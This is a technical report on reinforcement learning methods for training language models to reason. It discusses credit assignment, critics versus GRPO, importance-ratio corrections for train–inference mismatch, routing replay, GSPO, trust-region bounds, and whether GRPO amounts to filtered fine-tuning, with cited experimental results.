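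Using the scores as rewards can change the optimal policy. If every acceptable step earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, a correct solution in five steps returns 1.5, while a wrong solution with 20 acceptable steps returns 2.0. The optimal policy would write many acceptable steps whether or not they helped reach the correct answer.

Rewarding the change in a score $\Phi$ avoids this. It is potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged if $\Phi$ is zero at every end state. On its own, though, it doesn't give finer credit than a critic at $\lambda = 1$. The added rewards from step $t$ onwards sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the weight on the step is $R - \Phi(s_t)$. Isolating a step's own contribution requires giving less weight to later changes in $\Phi$, as GAE does when $\lambda$ is below 1.

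Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, use the scores themselves instead of their changes, and mix them with the checker's reward:

$$r = a\, r_{\text{process}} + (1-a)\, r_{\text{checker}}.$$

If the process score is a single number from 0 to 1 for each response, a wrong response beats a correct one when its process score is higher by more than $(1-a)/a$. At $a = 0.7$, a lead of 0.43 is enough. At $a = 0.5$ or below, a wrong response can't beat a correct one, but a policy that can't solve a problem reliably may still give up some accuracy for higher step scores.

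Zhang and colleagues train their process reward model so that the score of each step agrees with the scores of later steps. The average inconsistency between neighbouring steps was 0.174, compared with 0.281 for a conventional model. They report that reinforcement learning with 2,500 training examples matched baselines that needed 50,100. The training results are better evidence for the method than the lower inconsistency, because consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gave every step the same score would be perfectly consistent until the final answer.

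### Moving credit without estimating value

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each token by how close the policy came to choosing another one. The margin is the difference between the two highest next-token probabilities. In a response with a positive advantage, tokens with a small margin receive up to four times the weight of tokens with a large one. For example, three tokens with margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20 receive 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the response's advantage. In a response with a negative advantage, tokens with a small margin receive less of the penalty. In both cases, the average credit per token still equals the response's advantage.

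This takes almost no extra compute, because the trainer already computes the probabilities. A small margin means that the policy gave the leading options similar probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the chosen option raised the chance of success. Every token's weight has the same sign as the response's advantage, so the harmful second step in the earlier example would still have a positive weight.

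Over five sets of training problems, the method raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 29.40% with GRPO to 35.95%, a gain of 6.55 points. On a second model, the average gain over three sets was 4.75 points, which was not statistically significant in a t-test.

The trained models also wrote answers two to three times longer. For the smaller model, the average rose from 1,208 to 3,275 tokens. The two GRPO runs with the shortest answers trailed their margin-based counterparts by the most, so part of the benefit may come from avoiding unusually short answers. Liu and colleagues say that their experiments don't separate the two effects. They also didn't test random token weights, so whether it matters which tokens get the extra credit is unknown.

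### Is a value model worth the trouble?

Alibaba's Qwen team left value models out of its work on stable training. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to develop general and scalable ways to make such models reliable. They report this from experience, without an experiment to test it.

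Chen and colleagues' benchmark supports the complaint about standard critics, but Qi and colleagues' results count against the stronger claim that a reliable critic may be impossible. Their method matched or exceeded a group-based baseline on mathematics with models of 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, the largest of which were about the size of the model in the Qwen team's experiments. It also improved learning from rewards based on grading rubrics. It is less clear whether the approach is general, since most of the evidence comes from mathematics and the successful recipes differ.

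Even a useful critic may not be worth its cost. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their explanation concerns the batch size $B$, the number of trajectories in an update. The expected similarity between the estimated and true gradient directions is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

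where $c$ is the similarity that remains when noise has averaged out and $\nu$ measures the noise. A critic can lower $\nu$, but its errors can also lower $c$, and no batch size repairs that. For illustration, let PPO have $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and let GRPO have $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 64 trajectories PPO is ahead, 0.50 to 0.25. With 4,096 GRPO is ahead, 0.90 to 0.79.

The language model runs followed this pattern. In mathematics, with a model of 3 billion parameters, GRPO needed batches of 256 to match the version of PPO that relied least on its critic, and batches of 1,024 to overtake the version that relied most on it. On longer command-line tasks, GRPO caught up only at 2,048, the largest batch size tested, and each setting had only one training run. Conditions favoured the critics, at least in mathematics, where Wei and colleagues trained them in advance and gave them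 reference answers and solutions.

Even counting the critic's own computation, using one was more efficient at small budgets. With larger batches, GRPO reached similar accuracy with less computation. A company that can run large batches may therefore have good reason to omit the critic, even if it could make one reliable.

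## Training long responses with token-level updates

Training programs usually split large batches into mini-batches, as DeepSeek did, so only the first update uses responses from the current policy. Even that update isn't exactly on-policy, because the software that generates responses and the software that computes gradients give slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Most developers use an inference engine, such as SGLang or vLLM, for generation and a separate program, such as Megatron, for training.

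The reward for a long response applies to the whole response, but the update works token by token. In a December 2025 study, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team examined when such an update still raises the expected reward. They did not consider value models.

### The exact correction and its approximation

Let $\mu$ be the rollout policy, which generated the responses, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy that the next update will change. The importance ratio of a token is

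$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Responses from $\mu$ can estimate the policy objective of $\pi_\theta$ if each reward is multiplied by the ratio of the two response probabilities, which is the product of the token ratios:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\Bigl[R(x,y)\prod_t \rho_t\Bigr].$$

In the two-token example from the start of the report, one gradient step raised the probability of "a" from 0.6 to 0.656 and the probability of "b" after "a" from 0.5 to 0.574. The ratios for "ab" are 1.093 and 1.149, and their product is 1.256. Multiplying the old objective of 0.3 by that product gives 0.377, the correct new value.

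The exact gradient puts the whole product on every token, which makes it very noisy for long responses. To simplify it, write $\rho_t = 1+\delta_t$ and expand:

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j + \dots \approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t.$$

Dropping the products of small terms and differentiating the rest gives the token-level gradient:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\Bigl[R(x,y)\sum_t \rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Bigr].$$

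The approximation now weights each token only by its own ratio, $\rho_t$, which corrects the probability of the action taken in a given state. It leaves out the ratios of earlier tokens, which would correct the probability of reaching that state, and those of later tokens, which would correct the expected return from it.

In the two-token example the sum gives 1.242 instead of 1.256, a small error. Length makes it much worse:

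| Tokens | Ratio at every token | Exact product | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.001 | 21,900 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.000045 | −9 |

In practice, token probability ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but their exact product is still unusable for long responses. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang and recomputed the token probabilities in Megatron with the same parameters. The answers totaled about 20 million tokens, or nearly 10,000 per problem. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the KL divergence between the two systems' probabilities was about 0.0015 per token. That adds up to 15 over 10,000 tokens, so the exact ratio for a typical response would be less than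 one in a million. Because the ratios must average 1 across responses, a few rare responses would carry almost all the weight.

### Two sources of mismatch

Zheng and colleagues split each ratio into two factors. Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the rollout policy's parameters as the training software runs them. Then

$$\rho_t = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{software mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}\; r_t}.$$

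Software mismatch comes from rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition changes the last digits of a sum. The two programs add in different orders, and an inference engine's order may also change with the number of requests it is handling. Using lower precision during generation saves time and memory but increases the mismatch.

Staleness comes from updates made after the response was sampled, so it grows with the number of mini-batches per batch. In asynchronous training, generation continues during policy updates, so a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

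### Clipping

PPO and its descendants limit staleness by clipping. The simplified algorithm in the Qwen study, MiniRL, multiplies each token's contribution by

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } r_t > 1.27,\\ 0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } r_t < 0.8,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the reward minus the group's average. A token in a good response stops contributing once the policy has made it 27% more likely, and a token in a bad response stops once it is 20% less likely. Clipping doesn't correct the ratio. It removes the incentive to move that token's probability any further.

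The rule leaves some large weights in place. If a token had a probability of 0.001 during generation and 0.9 in the training software, its ratio is 900, and standard PPO keeps that weight in full when the advantage is negative. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out this danger. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps such weights, at 5 in the Qwen runs.

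### Routing replay and its bias

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each expert layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that activates only the few it scores highest for each token. When two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference can change which one runs. Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of routing decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Ratios above 2 or below one half were about ten times as common as in a dense model, which has no router.

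Routing replay records the experts used for a response and makes the training software reuse them. One version, vanilla routing replay (R2), records the choices that the training software makes before the first update, so it counters staleness. The other, rollout routing replay (R3), records the inference engine's choices, so it also counters software mismatch. In R3, the current router still computes the recorded experts' weights, so it can keep learning. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that these weights and the network's internal activations may still differ from those during generation. But in Ma and colleagues' test, R3 halved the KL divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's 0.00064.

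Fixing the experts biases the objective, because training improves a policy with fixed experts while users will get a policy whose router selects them. R2 avoids this bias in the first mini-batch, where the parameters haven't changed and the router would select the recorded experts anyway, but R3 introduces it in every mini-batch.

Researchers disagree about whether replay sends the gradient to the right experts. Ma and colleagues argue that only the experts that helped generate a token should receive its gradient, and they regard gradient sent to any others as noise. In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that replay withholds gradient from experts the current router would choose. The objection is correct if the aim is to improve the policy as it will actually run, but a biased gradient may still be better than one with wildly fluctuating ratios.

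Replay can add little to training time. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that R3 added 1.9% to the time per step, compared with 32% in another framework. R3 also cut the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38%, but the reward followed the same path with and without it, so reducing mismatch doesn't necessarily improve training.

### Experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model

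Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and then trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Each update used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 problems. To make the test deliberately hard, they ran the inference engine in 8-bit precision and the training software in 16-bit. They varied staleness by sampling enough responses for one, two, four or eight updates at a time. The test set was 90 competition problems, and the model attempted each one 32 times.

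With one update per batch there is no staleness, so the ratio corrects only software mismatch. The plain policy gradient with this correction was the most stable method and scored highest. Without the correction, training soon collapsed. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered accuracy. R3 reduced the mismatch but didn't raise accuracy, and it didn't prevent collapse without the correction.

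| Updates per batch | Best recipe | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | importance ratio alone | R3 gave no gain |
| 2 | ratio, clipping and R2 | R3 did worse; without clipping or replay, training collapsed |
| 4 | ratio, clipping and R3 | R2 did worse; without clipping or replay, training collapsed |
| 8 | ratio, clipping and R3 | R2 did worse |

The change from R2 to R3 fits the account of the bias. R2 leaves one update unbiased, which is half of the total with two updates but only an eighth with eight. Zheng and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. They plot accuracy over training but give no table of final scores, and they report that the stable recipes reached similar peak accuracy.

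Ma and colleagues had found R3 useful even with one update per batch. The Qwen team suggests that its results differ because the earlier runs lasted at most 180 steps and because they used 16-bit inference.

Jin and colleagues report the best accuracy during each run for a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. With one update per batch of 2,048 responses, GRPO reached 77.7% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on AIME 2025. Adding R3 gave 74.9% and 65.4%, and adding TIS gave 80.0% and 71.3%. With four updates per batch, plain GRPO fell to 62.2% and 50.8%. These results agree with the Qwen study's findings that staleness hurts training and that R3 helps little without it. Plain GRPO doesn't correct for software mismatch, yet it learned with one update per batch, so the collapse in the Qwen runs may be partly due to their 8-bit inference.

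The Qwen results show that token ratios are a useful correction, but are weaker evidence that the first-order approximation is accurate. At the mismatch Ma and colleagues measured, the product and the sum already differ greatly for a response of 10,000 tokens, yet the simplest token-level method was the most stable. A plausible explanation is that rounding errors have little to do with whether an answer is right, so their effects on the gradient largely cancel across responses. Policy updates depend on the reward, so the changes they cause are less likely to cancel.

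### One ratio for the whole response

Five months earlier, the same team had rejected token ratios altogether. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that a ratio can correct a mismatch between distributions only on average over many samples, whereas GRPO has one sample from each next-token distribution. They concluded that GRPO's objective was ill-posed. In the December study, they argue instead that token ratios are justified while the two policies stay close.

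Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) gives each response a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s(y) = \Bigl(\prod_t r_t\Bigr)^{1/T}.$$

Every token in the response gets this weight, and clipping keeps or drops the response as a whole. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, then $s = 1.001$ regardless of the response's length. The clipping range is therefore much narrower than GRPO's, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the paper's experiment.

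GSPO's weight also differs from the exact correction. At the upper clipping limit, a response of 10,000 tokens has an exact ratio of about 55, but GSPO gives it a weight of 1.0004. When the policies are identical, $s$ is 1 and the GSPO gradient is the ordinary gradient with each response's contribution divided by its length. The same division lowered accuracy in the December study.

GSPO nevertheless trains mixture-of-experts models well. After one gradient update, about 10% of the experts active for a given response change, which makes token ratios jump. Their average over a long response is much steadier. With four updates per batch on a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO needed no routing replay and learned faster than GRPO with it, even though GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests on a mixture-of-experts model, GRPO peaked at an average of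 48.8% over four benchmarks and collapsed at step 120, while GSPO reached 66.8% and did not collapse.

GSPO's clipping may matter more than its sequence ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same kind of model with this clipping, once with the sequence ratio as a weight and once without it. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which is unsurprising because the weights were confined so close to 1.

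GSPO also works in combination with R3. *Stale but Stable* compared GSPO and GRPO, both with R3, at two levels of staleness. On AIME 2024, GSPO scored 34.0% and 33.1% at the two levels, while GRPO scored 31.8% and 29.6%. Developers still use GSPO for longer tasks. For example, *ACLArena* (2026) uses it in every stage of its agent training.

### How the error grows with length

The first-order approximation has an exact error term, which Li and colleagues derive. So do Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. With $J(\mu)$ for the expected reward of the rollout policy,

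$$J(\theta) - J(\mu) = \mathbb E_\mu\Bigl[R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Bigr] + \mathbb E_\mu\Bigl[R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Bigl(\prod_{j>t}\rho_j-1\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The left-hand expectation is the gain that the token-level objective predicts, and the other is the error. The error term multiplies the change at each token by the change in everything after it. In the two-token example, the error is $0.3\times0.093\times0.149 = 0.004$. A response of $T$ tokens has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of tokens, so the classical bound on the error grows with the square of the length.

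Li and colleagues derive bounds that grow more slowly. In the table, $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any token and $D$ is the KL divergence for the whole response. The last row instead uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. There, $\epsilon$ is the largest total variation at any token and $V$ is the total variation for the whole response. The reward lies between 0 and 1.

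| Bound on the error | Growth with length | Value at $T = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| $T(T-1)\,\delta$ | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| $\tfrac43\,T^{3/2}\,\delta$ | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| $2T\sqrt{\delta D}$ | $T$, if $D$ stays fixed | 8.2 |
| $4T\epsilon V$ | $T$, if $V$ stays fixed | 4.1 |

The values assume $\delta = 0.0001$, $D = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.005$ and $V = 0.05$. An update is certain to help only if its predicted gain exceeds the bound. No policy can gain more than 1, so even a bound of 4.1 is of little practical use. The assumptions are also generous, because a total divergence of 0.01 over 4,096 tokens is about 600 times smaller per token than Ma and colleagues measured for a mixture-of-experts model before any update.

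Qi and colleagues prove another bound that doesn't depend on the worst token. For rewards up to 1, it is four times the expected sum of the total variation over the tokens. This matters because Li and colleagues argue for removing whole responses on the grounds that the worst token governs all of their own bounds.

### Dropping responses, or measuring the change differently

Li and colleagues' method, trust region masking, computes the KL divergence at every token. If the largest value exceeds a threshold, the whole response contributes nothing to the update. The error bound holds only if the divergence is below the threshold for every text the policy could reach, and then the mask would remove nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the mask as a check on that condition and a way to discard responses with extreme ratios.

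Long responses are more likely to fail the test. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens pass, but only 37% of those with 10,000. Averaging over tokens instead of taking the maximum mostly removes this effect.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter dense model and the AIME 2025 benchmark. Training was unstable with PPO clipping but stable with a limit of 0.05 on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average. When these limits were doubled, each failed on its own, but using both together worked. The 0.05 limit is 500 times the value in the table above, so the bound can't explain why that limit worked.

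Jin and colleagues also drop whole responses, but they select them by expert use instead of probabilities. They remove the 8% whose use of experts differs most between generation and training, comparing only responses of similar length. In asynchronous training, adding this method to TIS raised average peak accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 by 5.5 points, and the combination scored 4.5 points higher than R3. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes another training system, likewise predicts that R3 will have limited effects in asynchronous training, where mismatch has many other causes.

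Qi and colleagues keep the responses but change the clipping rule. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, so ordinary clipping blocks the update even though the probability has changed by less than one percentage point. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although the change is 19 percentage points. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), instead estimates how far the new policy has diverged from the old one at each token. If the estimated divergence is too large, DPPO blocks updates that would increase it. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

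Their results contradict part of the Qwen recipe. On the small test from their work on critics, which used only problems the model could already solve, MiniRL collapsed, and it collapsed sooner with TIS. MiniRL's clipping compares $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it doesn't account for software mismatch. When Qi and colleagues changed DPPO to make the same comparison, it collapsed too. Most of the damage came from at most 0.5% of updates, those that cut the probability of a token in a wrong response by more than 0.5.

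On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, DPPO without R3 outperformed GRPO and another baseline with R3, and adding R3 improved DPPO further. Neither team tested the other's exact setup, but measuring change from the policy that actually generated the text is the safer choice. It also avoids recomputing the old probabilities, which Qi and colleagues say can save about 25% of training compute.

### Which objective each method optimises

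| Method | Weight on a token's log-probability gradient | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Exact correction | $A\prod_j\rho_j$ | expected reward of the current policy |
| Token ratios | $A\rho_t$ | first-order approximation to the expected reward |
| Clipping and DPPO | $A\rho_t$, or 0 for blocked tokens | the approximation, without changes that have gone too far |
| TIS | $A\min(\rho_t, c)$ for a cap $c$ | the approximation, with large corrections cut short |
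| Routing replay | $A\rho_t$, computed with recorded experts | the approximation for a policy with fixed experts |
| GSPO | $A\,s(y)/T$ | average reward weighted by the geometric mean ratio |
| Trust region masking | $A\rho_t$, or 0 for the whole response | the approximation on responses that pass the test |

The approximation is close to the exact ratio when a response's log-ratios add up to much less than 1. If they add up to 0.1, the exact ratio is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. In a 10,000-token response whose token probabilities all drift the same way, a total of 0.1 allows each probability to change by only 0.001%. A clipping range of 20% or more per token can't enforce such a limit. Staying within it depends mainly on small updates, few updates per batch and software that closely reproduces the rollout probabilities.

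## An experiment that replaced reinforcement learning with filtered fine-tuning

The policy gradient differs from supervised fine-tuning only in where the responses come from and how much weight each one gets. Soumya Rani Samineni and colleagues at Arizona State University think this difference is too small to justify the apparatus of reinforcement learning when a model writes a single response. In *RL in Name Only?*, they argue that GRPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, with a checker labelling each one right or wrong. To test this, they trained the same models with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning.

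They argue from two features of DeepSeek's decision process. The state is only a string of past actions, so they see writing a response as assembling one large action, as in the response-level formulation, rather than moving through an environment. The reward comes only at the end, and GRPO spreads it equally over the tokens, so a token's weight doesn't depend on the expected reward at that point in the text. They conclude that GRPO reduces to "filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning". In each round, the current model writes responses, a checker labels them, and the update makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

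### The reduction step by step

For one question with $G$ responses, GRPO maximises the following expression minus a KL penalty:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\bigl(r_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr).$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of response $i$, $A_i$ is its group advantage and $r_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of its token $t$. The table lists the steps of the derivation.

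| Step | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop the KL penalty | Assumption: other studies found that it had little effect |
| 2 | Drop the clipping | Assumption: every ratio lies within the clipping range |
| 3 | Move the advantage outside the sum over tokens | Exact, because GRPO gives a response one advantage |
| 4 | Separate right responses from wrong ones | Exact for rewards of 1 and 0 |
| 5 | Differentiate | Exact |
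| 6 | Replace the group advantages with fixed weights | A change to the algorithm |

After step 5, the gradient is

$$\frac1G\Bigl[A^+\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t r_{i,t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}) + A^-\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t r_{i,t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\Bigr],$$

where $A^+$ is the advantage of a right response and $A^-$ that of a wrong one. When the policy hasn't changed since sampling, every ratio is 1 and this is a weighted sum of supervised gradients. The clipping assumption is safe there, but less so for later updates on the same batch.

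In their experiments, Samineni and colleagues put the importance ratios and the clipping back. They also skip groups in which all the responses are right or all are wrong, which contribute nothing under GRPO either. Their combined variant then differs from GRPO only in having no KL penalty and in always using weights of +0.5 and −0.5. In a group of five with one right response, GRPO's weights would be +2 and −0.5.

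### The experiments

Samineni and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must reach a target number using three or four given numbers and basic arithmetic. The models generated five responses per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long. Besides the combined variant, the researchers tested training on only the correct responses and on only the incorrect ones. The table gives the test accuracy reported in the paper.

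| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 22.67 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 78.24 | 37.73 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.19 | 76.87 | 42.43 | 70.82 |
| Right responses only | 51.71 | 74.98 | 44.01 | 53.57 |
| Wrong responses only | 55.27 | 76.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 55.72 | 76.37 | 37.86 | 65.89 |

The combined variant stays within two points of GRPO on GSM8K but trails it by 5.5 points on Countdown with the larger model. With about 1,000 test problems, the choice of problems alone would typically produce a gap of about two points, so the 5.5-point gap deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Samineni and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and tested it on the harder MATH-500. The untrained model scored 40.8%, GRPO 34.0% and the combined variant 49.4%. They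 describe the combined variant's 15-point lead over GRPO as "slightly" better.

On GSM8K, the two methods also scored within 1.3 points of each other with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But GSM8K may be a poor test for comparing methods, since even training on wrong responses alone worked. The 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, had already been tuned for mathematics, yet the paper lists its accuracy before training as 0.07. It could probably solve many of the problems but didn't write its answers in the form the checker required. If much of the gain comes from learning this format, quite different methods can reach similar scores.

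### The same update under two names

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, a 2025 note by Davis and Recht, helps to show what the fixed weights optimise. It considers any method that samples a group of answers from the current model, weights each one according to whether it is right and how many of the others are right, and then makes a supervised update. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer to the question, the expected update is

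$$\kappa(p)\,\nabla_\theta p,$$

where $\kappa(p)$ is the average gap between the weight a sample would get if it were right and the weight it would get if it were wrong. As long as this gap is positive, the method performs gradient ascent on an increasing function of $p$. In other words, it is a policy gradient method.

With weights of +0.5 and −0.5, the gap is 1, so the expected update is exactly $\nabla_\theta p$. The combined variant is then REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and a constant baseline of 0.5. This calculation leaves out clipping, division by length and skipped groups. If groups of five are skipped when all their answers are right or all are wrong, the gap for an answer halves when the other four are all right or all wrong, which gives $\kappa(p) = 1 - \tfrac12[p^4 + (1-p)^4]$. The table compares this with three other methods, using Davis and Recht's large-group limits for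 the last two.

| Weights | Training increases | $\kappa$ at $p=0.1$ | $\kappa$ at $p=0.5$ | $\kappa$ at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ±0.5, mixed groups of five only | nearly $p$ | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Average over the right answers | $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

All four move the model in the same direction on a single question but differ in how much weight they give each question. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

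The same formula covers training on right responses alone. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) likewise describes such methods as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0. Training on wrong responses alone scored zero on Countdown, although its expected update is also $\nabla_\theta p$, up to a constant, because making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely.

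The failure must therefore come from something the expectation leaves out, possibly noise. Lowering the probability of one wrong response raises the probability of every other response, and on a hard problem most of those are wrong too. Skipping groups also matters because, at a success rate of 10%, it cuts the expected update from wrong responses to about a third but barely affects the update from right ones. Samineni and colleagues suggest that harder tasks need positive examples to guide learning.

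The algebra in the derivation is correct, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was unnecessary. The combined variant samples from the current policy and follows the gradient of expected reward, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't do.

### Equal credit and longer answers

The two features that Samineni and colleagues criticise are also less closely connected than they suggest. No step in the derivation uses the form of the state. Equal credit comes from GRPO's choice of advantage at step 3. As Shen and colleagues show, REINFORCE assigns one total return to every action in any Markov decision process, and a critic can give tokens unequal credit with the same states and terminal reward.

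Samineni and colleagues also attribute the growth of responses during training to equal credit. They measured the length of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on the Countdown test set. Under GRPO and the combined variant, wrong responses first became shorter and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. When the model trained only on correct responses, neither kind changed much in length. They conclude that the wrong responses drive the growth, and that longer traces are therefore not evidence of better reasoning.

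The comparison links the growth to training on wrong responses, but equal credit alone doesn't explain it. Long wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token than short ones only when the loss divides by length, as in the earlier example with four responses. Samineni and colleagues mention this division but report no run that keeps the wrong responses and removes the division. The average is also hard to interpret because, as the model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which may lead to longer attempts.

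Something other than the division could also make responses longer. In a comparison described below, GRPO made responses longer even though the loss used DAPO's token weighting instead.

### Filtered fine-tuning as a baseline

Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers is called rejection sampling, and it is older and simpler than GRPO. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of it with policy gradient methods on about 860,000 mathematics problems. In RAFT, the model writes several responses to each prompt (four in this experiment), trains on the correct ones, and then samples again. RAFT++ adds importance ratios and clipping. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

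| Method | Responses used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | right | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | right | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of ±1 | right and wrong | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | right and wrong, mixed groups only | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | right and wrong | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| PPO | right and wrong | 52.5 | 26.9 |

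RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO without using any wrong responses. It learned faster at first, but its outputs soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it. REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ on both models. Xiong and colleagues traced much of its disadvantage to prompts that the model always got wrong. With rewards of ±1 and no baseline, training on such a prompt pushes down the probability of every sampled answer without showing the model a better one. Leaving these prompts out helped, while dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference.

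These results support the practical side of the Arizona State argument. A simple filter can replace most of GRPO's components, at least when the model keeps producing fresh samples. Samineni and colleagues say Reinforce-Rej excludes wrong responses and slightly underperforms GRPO, but Xiong and colleagues' description and table contradict both points.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested training on samples drawn only from the starting model. The task was to work out an integer by filtering and transforming a range of numbers. For filtered fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base generated 192 responses per prompt in a single round, and Chaudhry then trained a new copy of the model on the correct ones for several epochs. GRPO instead sampled from the current policy at each of its 300 steps. Chaudhry used 27 trial runs to tune the settings for fine-tuning but only one recipe for GRPO, which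 favoured fine-tuning.

GRPO still scored higher than filtered fine-tuning with all three sets of training prompts. The scores were 74.3% and 65.9% with 100 easy prompts, and 78.8% and 69.6% with 100 prompts of mixed difficulty. The two methods had the same number of samples in both of these comparisons. With 73 prompts that the starting model solved only some of the time, the scores were 77.8% and 66.9%. The starting model scored 67.3%, so one round of filtered fine-tuning changed its accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points.

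Repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds, each on samples from the latest model, raised the score from 66.9% to 70.1% and closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO. Fresh samples may explain that gain, but the repeated version also took more optimiser steps. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO's more frequent sampling, its use of wrong answers, its higher learning rate or its larger number of samples on these prompts. The fine-tuning data also contained few solutions to hard problems (595 of 7,961 in the mixed set), and Chaudhry notes that balancing the data might help. The experiment used one task, one model and three seeds. This recipe for filtered fine-tuning fell short of GRPO in that setting, but a better recipe might match it.

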